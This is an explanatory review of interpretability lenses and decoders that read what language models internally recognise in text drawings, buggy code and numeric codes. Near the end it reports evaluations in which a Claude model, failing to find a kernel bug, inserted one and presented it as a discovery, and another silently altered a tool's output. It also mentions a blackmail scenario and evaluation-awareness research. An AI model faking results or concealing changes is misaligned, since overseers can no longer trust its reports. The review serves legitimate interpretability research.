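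A readout can also reflect the model's internal state accurately but describe the input wrongly. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, which raised "python" in the readout. They repeated this with tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the readout by several standard deviations, while a probe for the property, with its J-space component removed, moved by no more than about one standard deviation. The probe moved by three to six standard deviations when the input actually had the property. So a file name or a user's remark that suggests a face could put "face" in the readout of a drawing of something else.

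### Readouts that nobody can interpret

Gurnee and colleagues report that they can interpret the top words at most, but not all, positions in the workspace layers. They offer three possible explanations for the rest: noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts without a single-token name, and real content that they fail to recognise. They haven't measured how common these uninterpretable readouts are. This weakens the case for any individual label, because an apt word is weaker evidence if half of the neighbouring positions return nonsense than if one in fifty does.

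Follow-up work suggests that at least some of the trouble comes from the lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant called the J++-lens, which sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster and then combines the results. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret a J-lens readout as an average over the outputs the model may produce later. They propose a modified lens and report that it is significantly better at reading correct intermediate concepts. If a modified lens can recover a concept that the original lens missed in the same model, the concept was already present in the model.

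The lens also favours features that Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) call coherent in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Roughly, these are directions along which a small disturbance grows, and grows similarly across different states of the model. When the researchers changed a task to make its features more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as the theory predicted. The lens might therefore miss a representation of a face that is important to the model but influences the output differently in every drawing.

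### Words longer than one token

A lens can return only vocabulary items, as the first premise states, and this limit causes its own errors. In a scenario where an AI system discovers material for blackmail, the J-lens can return only fragments such as "black" and "ext". The reader has to guess how each fragment continues. That is easy in a story about blackmail but wouldn't be in an SVG file, where "black" could be the colour of a circle. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the reader must notice that they belong together.

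The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in an appendix, has one vector for each of about 12,700 common words, whatever their length in tokens. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that stop just before w would naturally appear and never use it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position. They then compute

t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

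where μ_w(ℓ) is the average activation before w at layer ℓ, μ(ℓ) is the average over all the words, and Σ_ℓ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The term λI adds a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The subtraction leaves what is distinctive about contexts that lead to w. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, a step called whitening, then reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Suppose that μ_w − μ is (2, 1), that the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, and that λ is negligible. The template is then (0.5, 1), so the second coordinate counts for more although its difference is smaller.

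The template lens resembles the J-lens for a mathematical reason. Stein's lemma implies that if activations were Gaussian and the chance of saying w depended only on the activation, the template would approximate the average gradient of that chance. Neither condition holds exactly. On 126 multi-step prompts whose unspoken intermediate was one to four tokens long, the J-lens got sharply worse as the intermediate got longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. Templates also work in interventions. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" template, the model's answer changed from Russian to German.

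However, the sceptic's argument also applies to the template lens. Someone still has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found a small set of words that ranked high on a large fraction of transcripts despite having no apparent relevance to them. They deleted these words from the vocabulary, which they admit is not a principled solution. A reader could easily have mistaken one of these words for the model's label for an unfamiliar drawing.

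The oracle lens removes the fixed word list. The researchers first train a reconstructor, a model that maps any phrase to an approximate template vector, and then freeze it. They then train a second model, the oracle, to take an activation and generate phrases whose vectors approximate it when added together with non-negative weights. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained on average 31% of the variance of whitened activations from held-out transcripts. This percentage doesn't measure how many of the phrases are true, because a false phrase's vector can still point in a partly useful direction.

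At most positions, the oracle's phrases look like continuations of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and other delimiters they often comment on the situation. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the oracle produced "expose his affair and" at an email's sign-off. Gurnee and colleagues sampled the model's own continuations at some of the delimiters where the oracle had commented and found only ordinary text, so the comments weren't simply predictions of what came next. They also ran the oracle on the ASCII face, a buggy program and the fluorescent protein, but these are again single examples.

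*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes another readout for longer concepts, along with a check that tests the second premise. The readout derives a direction for each candidate from the candidate's text alone, then ranks the candidates by comparing these directions with the activation. The check keeps the list of candidates fixed and swaps in a different activation. If the ranking doesn't change accordingly, it reflects the list rather than the model.

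### Decoders that write sentences

Other methods describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert the activation into a separate prompt and have the model itself describe it. Researchers can also train a model, called an activation oracle, to accept activations as input and answer questions about them. They could ask the oracle what a drawing shows, even if the prompt containing the drawing didn't include that question.

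A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to reconstruct activations instead of answering questions. A verbalizer turns an activation h into an English description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer when the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is small. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbalizer is a copy of the model under study that receives h in place of a word's embedding. Training became unstable when both parts were exact copies of that model, so they first get supervised training on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text.

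These decoders can name things that no single token covers, but they can also confabulate, producing claims with no basis in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues think the oracle lens is less prone to this than an NLA. An NLA's two parts are trained together, so the reconstructor can learn to use a false statement. For instance, if "a sad clown" always accompanied activations from drawings with curved lines, the phrase would help reconstruction whether or not the drawing showed a clown.

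*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev that an explanation that identifies an activation doesn't necessarily describe it well. A decoder's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder, and Chalnev concluded that the retrieval score mostly confirmed that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

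The other danger is text inversion, where a decoder may just rewrite the text that the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language. It is especially serious for non-linguistic inputs. The decoder is also a capable language model, so if it recovered the punctuation of a drawing from the activation, it could recognise the face itself. The label would then come from the decoder rather than the studied model.

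Researchers test for this by fine-tuning a model to hint at a word such as "moon" without ever saying it, and then checking whether a decoder can name the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* applied existing verbalizers, without retraining them, to twelve such models and found that the explanations stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The decoder can't have copied the word from the text, but it might have guessed it from the hints.

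Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) answer that objection better in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They decoded the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. If both models process the same text, subtraction removes much of what their activations share, including information about the text. The decoder still recovered the secret word for most of the models, which is good evidence that decoders can read information that isn't in the input, at least when fine-tuning has put it there.

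Neither result gives a rate of confabulation, because a decoder that names the secret word may also write several false sentences around it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a less favourable result. On WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations, an activation oracle predicted the marker with an AUC of 0.562, compared with 0.431 for the same base model without the oracle's training. The J-lens with the extended word list reached 0.821 on the same benchmark. A decoder that writes sentences is therefore not necessarily more accurate than one that produces a ranked list of tokens.

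*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test closer to labelling an input. It uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages and checks whether an NLA can reveal a writer's native language from the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model. That information could help the model predict the next word, but the model has probably not learned to state it unprompted. The same kind of test would suit drawings, with the NLA revealing what a drawing shows instead of a writer's native language.

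### Replications on open models

The spider prompt on Gemma is one sign that the J-lens works outside Claude. Nanda and two students attempted a much broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, building their lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000 and writing new test sets suited to the model. The multilingual results replicated in both readouts and interventions, and the typo results also replicated. Association scores were low, but Nanda counts the result as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked far above the rest.

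Other results were weaker. Swapping an item that the model had silently chosen had a small positive effect on what it reported. In the multi-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate at all, which he says could be due to experimental error or a less capable model. He accepts the paper's core claims but expects many false positives, and he recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

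*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) ran both lenses on Minerva-7B, another open model, to look for tokens that the model holds internally but suppresses. The J-lens found slightly more than the logit lens at every depth. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, it found 25 tokens, including all 21 that the logit lens found. In the first 35%, each lens found some tokens that the other missed, which looks more like noise than a real advantage. Intervening along the target direction produced 11 corrections, while intervening along a random direction or an unrelated token's direction produced none. This is evidence against the idea that any large enough disturbance would have had the same effect.

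The replications rely mainly on ordinary text, but Nanda's includes one input that isn't language. Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". His team found these tokens in readouts of puns, crossword clues and ambiguous lines of verse, and also in the readout of a gibberish string of letters, digits and punctuation. Pushing against the tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and rhymes, but removing them had little effect, and Nanda calls the findings preliminary. The tokens were a sensible response to the gibberish, whereas a meaningless readout might have named a random object. The example also shows how much a readout depends on the tokenizer, because a model with no single token for "what does it mean" could be in the same state without the J-lens showing it.

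Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the face or the protein. Comparing a drawn face with a scrambled copy on an open model should be fairly easy, because Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and prompts, and 25 short prompts were enough to build a usable lens for Qwen.

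## Faces and animals drawn in text characters

In October 2025, Tarng and two colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model recognises what a piece of text depicts. They cut drawings down, moved parts around and recorded which of the model's features stayed active. Their team's earlier work had covered simpler visual properties of text, such as how a model keeps track of line breaks and table layout.

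The researchers called the results preliminary and asked readers to treat them like findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The results show which features were active on particular drawings, but not how often the same thing happens across many drawings.

### One feature for eyes in drawings and in prose

Tarng and colleagues had Claude generate smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed every comment and description, and ran the drawings through Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer, they found a feature that was active on the eyes of the ASCII face, the circles that form the eyes in the SVG face, and prose about eyes in several languages.

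An @ in a drawing, the word "eye" and a line of code that places a black circle of radius 5 at certain coordinates look nothing alike as text. A feature that tracked only punctuation or only vocabulary would not activate on both the drawings and the prose. The simplest explanation is that the feature represents eyes in any of these forms.

The researchers don't list the words that this feature's direction promotes, so we can't yet call it an internal label. They do have that evidence for "say smile", a feature they found in the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its direction promotes words related to smiling, and in prose it is active on the tokens that most often precede "smile". On the ASCII face, it is active just before the mouth. The next characters are slashes and underscores, so the feature decodes to a word that is neither in the drawing nor about to appear. However, it refers to a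 part of the face that the model hasn't read yet, so it is as much a prediction about the drawing as a label for it.

Features like "say smile" are called motor features, by analogy with the nerve cells that drive muscles. Gurnee and colleagues later defined the term numerically. A feature counts as motor if, in the contexts where it is most active, the actual next token is more than 10% of the time among the ten words that the Jacobian lens gives for the feature. A feature could pass this test because of its behaviour in prose and still be active on drawings, where the word never follows.

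Tarng and colleagues studied the base model of Sonnet 4.5, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. They gave it an SVG drawing of a dog and found features for many body parts. Several features often overlapped on one line of code, but each was most active on the correct part. The eyes, nose and mouth features were also active on the ASCII face, and the slashes of its forehead activated a feature for size.

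A nose feature that is most active on the drawn nose is much better evidence that the model has located the nose than the word "nose" in a list of words from a lens.

The researchers also tried a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test of how well models draw. Features for wheels, feet, tail and eyes were active on the corresponding code, and a feature for soft or fluffy texture was active on the wings. Motor features for "bird" were only very weakly active. Someone looking for a label for the whole picture may therefore find only a weak one, even when the model responds clearly to the parts.

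### What has to come before an eye

The eyes feature in Haiku 3.5 was inactive on a lone @, but it took very little context to activate it. One underscore for the top of the head, a slash on each side and two @s were enough, in a drawing roughly like this:

```
    _
   / \
   @ @
```

In SVG, a single circle for the head was enough.

To tell that an @ is below the forehead, a model has to compare their positions within their lines. Tarng and colleagues found that the feature is sensitive to the number of characters in each line, which we would expect if the model makes this comparison. In SVG, the feature is sensitive to the width and height of the whole image.

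They also list the circles' colour among the cues that matter, yet later describe the features as fairly resilient to changes in colour and radius. Both could be true if colour affects how active the features are without switching them off, but they give no measurements to settle this.

In another test, the researchers gave the model a complete face with a yellow fill but moved the eyes (the @s) above it, and the feature became inactive. This shows that the feature needs earlier evidence of a face, but not that it requires the eyes to be in the right position. Moving the eyes up also moves them earlier in the text, and the vector at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the vectors at the eyes can't reflect the face that follows. To show that position also matters, the researchers would have to put the eyes after the head but in the wrong place, such as below the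 chin.

SVG makes it easier to separate order from position, because a shape's coordinates determine where it appears, regardless of where its code is in the file. The order of the code only determines which shapes cover others. The dog's eyes are made of four circles. When the researchers moved the code for one circle above the code for the torso, the eyes feature became less active on that circle but stayed active on the other three.

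A dog drawn by a person gave a similar result. The artist had written the code for the nose before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. When the researchers moved the nose circle after the eyes, a nose feature appeared. Reordering the shapes doesn't change the picture unless they overlap. The feature therefore reflects what the model can infer by that point in the file, which may be much less than a person sees in the finished drawing. A researcher who checks only the nose's tokens could miss a nose that the model recognises a few lines later.

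Features for eyes, mouth, legs and head were active on the human artist's dog too, which also makes it less likely that they respond only to Claude's own style. That was a possibility because Claude had drawn the smileys and the first dog, and a model might recognise stock drawings of the kind it produces itself.

### A collar that activates a mouth feature

Once the code for the torso showed that the drawing was an animal, the eyes feature was also somewhat active on the ears and nose. Tarng and colleagues compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds or breakfast cereal.

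A feature for "mouth and lips" behaved similarly. In the original file, it was most active on the left jowl, one of the curves that form the dog's mouth. It was also slightly active at the start of the code for the tail, which is the same type of curve, but became inactive once the coordinates began, apparently because they didn't fit a mouth.

The researchers then moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, some to the top of the file and some to the bottom. The mouth feature was now most active on the dog's collar, a red rectangle with rounded corners. It stayed highly active through the whole definition of the collar and into the bell hanging from it.

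They suggest that the collar might have activated the feature because a rounded red rectangle could easily be a mouth in another picture, or because the collar was close to the eyes, in the code or in the image. They could tell these explanations apart by making the collar blue, or by leaving it red and moving its code further from the code for the eyes, but they leave such questions to future work.

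In either case, the mistake is evidence that the feature reflects the model's own guess rather than the researchers' expectations, because nobody who knows the drawing would expect a mouth on the collar. The mistake is also a reason for caution with unfamiliar drawings, since someone who saw only the feature's activity would have reported a mouth and had no way to detect the error.

These tests show that the features depend on how the parts of a drawing relate to one another, but not that the model has anything like a mental picture. The model might represent the layout in two dimensions and find the eyes within it, or it might have learned cues, such as that small round shapes which soon follow a large round shape are usually eyes. The tail shows that coordinates matter to some extent, while the collar and the artist's dog show that the order of the code matters a great deal, which fits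 the second account better. Tarng and colleagues did not investigate how the model turns characters into these features, and they list an internal picture as an open question. One could test for it by keeping the order of the code fixed and changing only the coordinates, so that the eyes end up outside the head.

### Turning a smile into a frown

The researchers also tested whether features can change what a model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the SVG code of a smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. The code described a yellow circle, two small black circles and a curve, with no labels. Without steering, the model drew almost the same face, with the smile a little lower.

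The researchers chose features for steering by looking at which ones were active on ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. They then added multiples of a feature's direction while the model was drawing. Steering against "say smile" produced a frowning face and also turned the ASCII face's smile into a frown. Steering towards "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and "say wrinkles" added wrinkles. The new drawings kept the original's bold colours and round shapes.

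The code for the mouth shows how small a change can turn a smile into a frown. In the example, it reads `M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60`. The curve starts at the point (30, 60), ends at (70, 60), and bends towards a control point at (50, 80) without reaching it. The vertical coordinate of its midpoint is

y = ¼ · 60 + ½ · 80 + ¼ · 60 = 70

SVG measures y downwards from the top of the image, so the middle of the mouth is lower than its corners and the face smiles. If the model wrote 60 instead of 80, the mouth would be a straight line. If it wrote 40, the midpoint would be at 50, above the corners, and the face would frown. The researchers found a gradual change of this kind, and about halfway between the smile and the frown, the model drew a neutral face with a straight mouth.

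The result is surprising because the same direction that makes words about smiling more likely in prose also changes the shape described by the numbers the model writes in an SVG file. The layers after the steered one must therefore be able to turn a named concept into geometry.

If the steering had only damaged the model's processing, it would more likely have produced broken code than a well-formed frown. The straight mouth at intermediate strength also suggests a specific effect. But Tarng and colleagues report no success rates and no comparison with random directions of the same size, so we know that the steering can work, but not how reliably.

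Motor features, which the researchers identify by their effect on the output, worked better for steering than perceptual features, which they identify by the concept's presence in the input. The researchers don't explain the difference, but these definitions suggest a reason. A perceptual feature's activation depends on earlier processing, while steering changes the drawing only if later layers turn the added direction into different output. A motor feature has already met a version of this condition. A perceptual feature for a smile may record that a smile is present without containing what the model needs to draw one. It might even work against the drawing, if later layers respond to it as they would to a finished mouth.

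None of this shows that the model uses a label when it reads a drawing. Without steering, it could have reproduced the smiley by copying most of the numbers from the prompt, whether or not it recognised a smile. Steering adds a direction while the model is drawing, so it shows only how the later layers can use that direction.

### Reading the face with lenses

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues added two readings of an ASCII face. The first, a Jacobian-lens reading of Sonnet 4.5, returned words for a face.

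The words in this reading come from the lens, whereas the eyes feature had only a researcher's description. But the reading wasn't tested in different contexts, as the feature was, so we don't know whether the words would disappear when the eyes feature does.

The second reading comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and uses the oracle lens, which describes an activation in short phrases. Gurnee and colleagues applied it at layer 67, about two thirds of the way through the model, to a single position, the space at the end of the row containing the eyes. They got ten phrases of four tokens each.

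That position is well chosen because a space has no meaning of its own. Any mention of a face in the phrases must therefore come from earlier parts of the drawing. By then the model has read the top of the head and both eyes, but not the mouth, which is in a later row. A description of a face at this point would be consistent with the finding that the first lines of a head are enough to activate the eyes feature.

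For two other examples in the same set, the researchers sampled five outputs and showed the one that best reconstructed the activation. For the face, they generated a single output without random sampling, so they didn't pick the most convincing of several attempts, though they did choose the drawing and the position.

Three methods, each used on a different Claude model or version, have found signs that the model recognises a drawn face, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one method. But all three used simple faces, which are among the most common things people draw with punctuation. A model could do well on those and poorly on almost everything else.

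### How well models recognise drawings

*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested recognition on a much wider range of drawings. It used 3,526 pieces of ASCII art by human artists, covering 359 concepts from animals and plants to buildings and logos. The average drawing has about 17 lines and 636 characters. Annotators removed any words from the drawings and discarded pictures that were ambiguous or impossible to recognise.

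Each question shows a drawing and asks which of four options it depicts, and the model must answer with a letter. The wrong options come at random from the same group of concepts, so a body part appears with other body parts. Scores are averages over concepts, so the most common subjects don't dominate. Guessing would score 25%, and three people who each answered 100 questions scored 100%, 98% and 97%.

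The researchers have since extended the benchmark to models from 2025. They gave models the drawing either as text or as an image, and the difference was large. If a model recognises a share p of the drawings and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

score = p + (1 − p) / 4

The last column of the table solves this for p, using the scores on text.

| Model | Score on text | Score on images | Implied share recognised from text |
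|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9% | not tested | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% | 8% |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may well score higher, but models from that period are the relevant comparison for the feature study. Opus 4, the only Claude model in the benchmark, scored only slightly above chance on text input. Yet Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller Claude model, has a feature that activates on the eyes of a smiley.

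These results are compatible, partly because the benchmark requires finer distinctions than the feature provides. An eyes feature could help a model tell a cat from a teapot, but not from a dog, and the wrong answer options for a cat are usually other animals. A model might correctly locate the eyes, ears and tail and still choose the wrong species. The drawings are also harder to recognize than a smiley, since many are large, abstract or unusual.

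The benchmark also provides some evidence of how models recognise drawings. Models did better on small drawings than large ones when given text, but better on large ones when given images. Jia and colleagues suggest that in a small drawing, the characters that identify the subject are often next to each other, so a model can associate a short string of punctuation with a dog. In a large drawing, the same features spread over many lines, and the model has to relate characters that are far apart in the text.

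They suspect that tokenization is the main obstacle. A tokenizer merges neighbouring characters into tokens of varying length, and one of their small drawings of a dog becomes 13 tokens. When one character is directly above another on the screen, their tokens may not show that they are aligned. A model can recover the alignment only by tracking how many characters each token contains.

An attempt to train the skill supports the researchers' view that models depend on short fragments. Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 28.3% before it was trained to give the right answers and 26.2% afterwards. When the training examples also included GPT-5's explanations of what individual parts of each drawing represent, the score rose to 35.7%. The researchers think the model learned to recognise and combine memorised fragments rather than gaining a better sense of two-dimensional layout. If they are right,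 the eyes feature may be typical in needing only a few characters of context, and its success on small faces may not carry over to large drawings.

Jia and colleagues also found that models that score high on ASCII art tend to do well on a test about pictures written as code, with a correlation of 0.85. If ASCII and SVG depend on a shared ability, as the shared eyes feature suggests, we would expect this correlation. But it could also arise without any shared mechanism, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

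In another experiment, they took 100 drawings that Llava-v1.6-34B, an open model that accepts text and images, had identified correctly in every format, and replaced some of the characters with spaces. With 20% of the characters gone, the model still chose the right answer from text 84% of the time, compared with 94% for people. However, it scored only 28.6% on text in the full benchmark. By the formula above, it recognised about 5% of those drawings and guessed most of its correct answers. A model that guesses will often choose the same letter again when the drawing changes slightly, so the 84% is weak evidence that it recognised the drawings.

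The benchmark would be good for testing internal labels on many drawings. In the text version, the drawing comes before the options, so the activations on the drawing cannot depend on the possible answers. Researchers could read those activations with a lens and compare the drawings that the model later identifies correctly with those it gets wrong. If the lens often showed the correct word even when the answer was wrong, the model would be recognising more than its score suggests. If the lens showed a wrong word instead, as with the dog's collar, that word would show what the model had mistaken the drawing for.

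## Buggy code, error codes and protein sequences

Checking a model's label for a program, log file or protein sequence takes more specialised knowledge than checking its label for a drawn face, which anyone can do by looking at the drawing. A model can also reach the right label in different ways. To find a bug that isn't flagged in the text, it has to relate lines of code to one another. To label a status code such as 404, or the exit code 137 of a killed process, it only needs to have learned the convention. With a protein, it may recognise the function or have memorised a famous sequence along with its name.

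### A feature for errors in code

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. They looked closely at features for program code because one can state exactly what is correct in code. One feature, from a dictionary of about a million, responded to errors.

They began with a short Python function that adds two arguments but misspells one of them as "rihgt", along these lines:

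```
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

Python accepts this definition and fails only when someone calls the function, so nothing in the text explicitly marks the error. The feature activated at the misspelled name and stayed active almost continuously afterward.

A feature for spelling mistakes would have responded the same way, so the researchers tested this one on English prose with typos. It was inactive there but active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, C and Scheme. It was also active on code with no misspelling, such as a division by zero or a function call with invalid input. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but they didn't claim that it covers every kind, and they suspect that other features represent other errors.

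The passages on which the feature is most active are weaker evidence than these hand-made tests. They include functions called `thisFunctionCrashes` and `hahahaICrash`, a module called `notAValidPythonModule` and a web address that begins with `wrong.host`. Programmers wrote this code to fail and named it accordingly, so a feature that responded only to the names would also be highly active on these passages. The hand-made tests avoid this problem because neither "rihgt" nor a division by zero contains words that signal an error.

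*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* singles out the code-error feature for praise but objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It argues that the study's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active. When Templeton and colleagues scored that feature and three others, they similarly found that strong activations fitted the description well and weak ones fitted it less well. A strong activation of the code-error feature on an unfamiliar program would therefore be a reason to look for a bug, but a weak activation would be little evidence of one.

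The researchers then clamped the feature, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. Clamping it to a large positive value on correct code made the model produce a false error message. When they used a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. For the function above, it would predict 5 for `add(2, 3)` instead of an error. When they also added `>>>`, which Python prints when it is ready for new code, the model rewrote the function correctly. This last effect depended on the details of the prompt.

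Suppressing the error feature is more informative than amplifying it. Amplifying it produced an error message, which shows what the feature can do, much as amplifying "say cat" puts whiskers on a smiley. Suppressing it removed the predicted error, which suggests that the prediction had depended on the feature. But the autoencoder's ReLU prevents negative activations in normal operation, so a large negative value may do more than cancel the feature and might push the model towards treating the code as correct. Setting the feature to exactly zero would be a cleaner test of whether the model relies on it. Each result also comes from a single prompt.

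Another feature in the same study shows that the model can represent what a function does even when its name doesn't describe it. The feature was active on the name `bar` when `bar` was a function that added numbers, and inactive when `bar` multiplied them. It was also active when `bar` called a second function, `foo`, that did the adding, but not when `bar` called a function that multiplied. Clamping the feature on while the model processed code with no addition led the model to treat that code as addition.

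The name `bar` is a traditional placeholder with no meaning of its own, so the model had to get the meaning from the definition, and in the second case from a chain of two definitions. A remembered association with a word does not easily explain this. The result also suggests how a model could recognise a bug without being told about it, since many bugs are a mismatch between what the code does and what its author evidently wanted.

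### A dictionary that changes during a loop

The misspelled variable at least looks odd. In the bug that Gurnee and colleagues used in 2026, every line can be valid by itself. A dictionary in Python is a table of keys and values, and the fault is to delete keys from one while a loop is still running over it, as in this function:

```
def drop_empty(d):
    for k in d:
        if not d[k]:
            del d[k]
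    return d
```

Python stops with an error if the dictionary changes size during the loop. The function works on a dictionary with no empty values, so a quick test might miss the problem.

Anthropic reports that "ERROR" was in the J-space while Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. The word indicates a problem but not its line or cause. The oracle lens, which describes an activation in phrases, was more specific when Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5. They read a single position, the indentation before the function's `return`, after the model had seen the whole loop. Two of the ten phrases were "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". When they let the model continue from the same position, it wrote only the expected text, "return d".

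These phrases fit the definition of an internal label well, because they explain what is wrong with the code and the model wasn't about to write them. However, the second phrase is partly wrong. Python raises a RuntimeError here, with the message "dictionary changed size during iteration", not a TypeError. TypeErrors are very common and occur when a program uses a value of the wrong kind.

The model may have predicted the wrong error, or the oracle may have picked a phrase whose vector was close enough to the right one. The readout alone can't show which happened, but it can be right about the nature of a fault and wrong about a detail. The mistake is visible here only because Python's behaviour is well documented. With a bug in a company's private code, a reader might be unable to tell which part of the phrase is correct.

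The model may also recognize a bug because it is common. Tutorials and programming forums frequently explain the mistake of deleting from a dictionary while looping over it, often with the error message beside the code. The model could have learned to associate the pattern with its explanation without working out what happens when the loop runs. A bug with no standard description would be a better test. Suppose one function returns a price in cents and another, fifty lines later, treats it as euros. Python gives no error message for this, so a readout about mismatched units could not come from a remembered one.

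Changing `for k in d` to `for k in list(d)` gives an easy matched control for the dictionary bug. It fixes the bug by looping over a copy of the keys, and it leaves nearly every token in place. "TypeError: dictionary changed" should then disappear. If "delete keys while iterating" still appeared, it would describe what the code does rather than the bug, since the corrected function also deletes keys in a loop.

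One reading hints at how a model might detect this kind of fault. At "for k" inside a code block, the oracle returned `, v in list(d.items()`, an ordinary continuation that includes the protective copy. If a model predicts the safe version when a loop begins, the unsafe version would differ from that prediction, and the mismatch could be the starting point for a label. This is speculation, but one could test it by checking whether the label is stronger on loops where the model predicted the copy with more confidence.

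The words that the Jacobian lens returns near a fault don't always name the fault. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. When it failed, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens returned "panic" at the moment of the decision and "fake" on the verb "add". In another evaluation, the model silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value, and "secret" appeared immediately after the wrong output. The model had evidently detected the error, because it corrected it, but "secret" describes how it handled the error. A search for words such as "error" and "wrong" would therefore have missed this case.

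Templeton and colleagues changed the model's behaviour through the code-error feature, which they had labelled themselves, while Gurnee and colleagues read the dictionary description from the model's activations without changing anything. To show that a model's behaviour depends on its internal description of a fault, researchers would have to do both on the same program. For example, they could remove the part of the activation that decodes to "dictionary changed" and check whether the model still predicts an error when asked to run the function.

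### Status codes and exit codes

Gurnee and colleagues describe no readings of status codes or exit codes, so their work leaves open whether Claude internally turns such a number into a word. The bug and protein examples don't settle the question, because both give the model a long input with many clues. A numeric code seems like the simplest case, since the model only has to know what the number stands for, but the three digits of 404 could also be a price or a room number.

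The closest result comes from a prompt in which a user mentions having taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and remarks that the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that remark, the Jacobian lens returned "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. Only the number differs between the two prompts, so it must account for the difference. A matched comparison like this would be useful for the dictionary bug.

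A number can therefore lead a model to a word for what the number means, several tokens later and before anyone asks about it. The result also depended on training. The base version, trained only to predict text, returned "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. If error codes behave the same way, a lens might find a label in an assistant model but miss it in the base model, even though both represent what the code means.

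However, a dose is a quantity, and 8,000 mg is dangerous because it is a lot. Status codes are identifiers written as numbers. A 403 means the server refuses access and a 404 means it can't find the page, but the size of the numbers doesn't explain the difference. When a model silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the J-lens returned "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". This blurring does little harm in an estimate of length, but a model that confused 403 with 404 would get the meaning wrong. It is also unclear how far the lens's number vectors match the ones the model calculates with. Swapping them changed the character count the model reported, but at normal strength it never redirected the answers to a set of questions about number words.

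The code-error feature offers a much weaker hint. One of the passages that activate it most strongly comes from a chat about a start-up script and contains the lines `sleep 5` and `exit 1`. An exit code of 1 means a program has failed. But a script that exits on purpose in the middle of a discussion about scripts has other signs of trouble around it, and one passage can't show whether the feature responds to those signs or to the numeral. Replacing the 1 with 0, the code for success, and leaving the rest unchanged would distinguish between them.

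A good test must also distinguish a label from a prediction. In ordinary text, "404" is very often followed by "Not Found", so a readout of "missing" straight after the number may only anticipate the next words. Server logs avoid this, because many of them record the status code and then the size of the response in bytes:

```
"GET /a7 HTTP/1.1" 404 196
"GET /a7 HTTP/1.1" 200 196
```

After the code in the first line, the model should predict another number, so a readout of "missing" there would be neither a copy of the input nor a guess at the next token. The address `/a7` doesn't hint that anything is missing, and the second line, where 200 means success, is the control. An unassigned code such as 474 would make a useful third line. If it also produced "missing", the model would be responding to the general look of a failed request rather than to the specific code.

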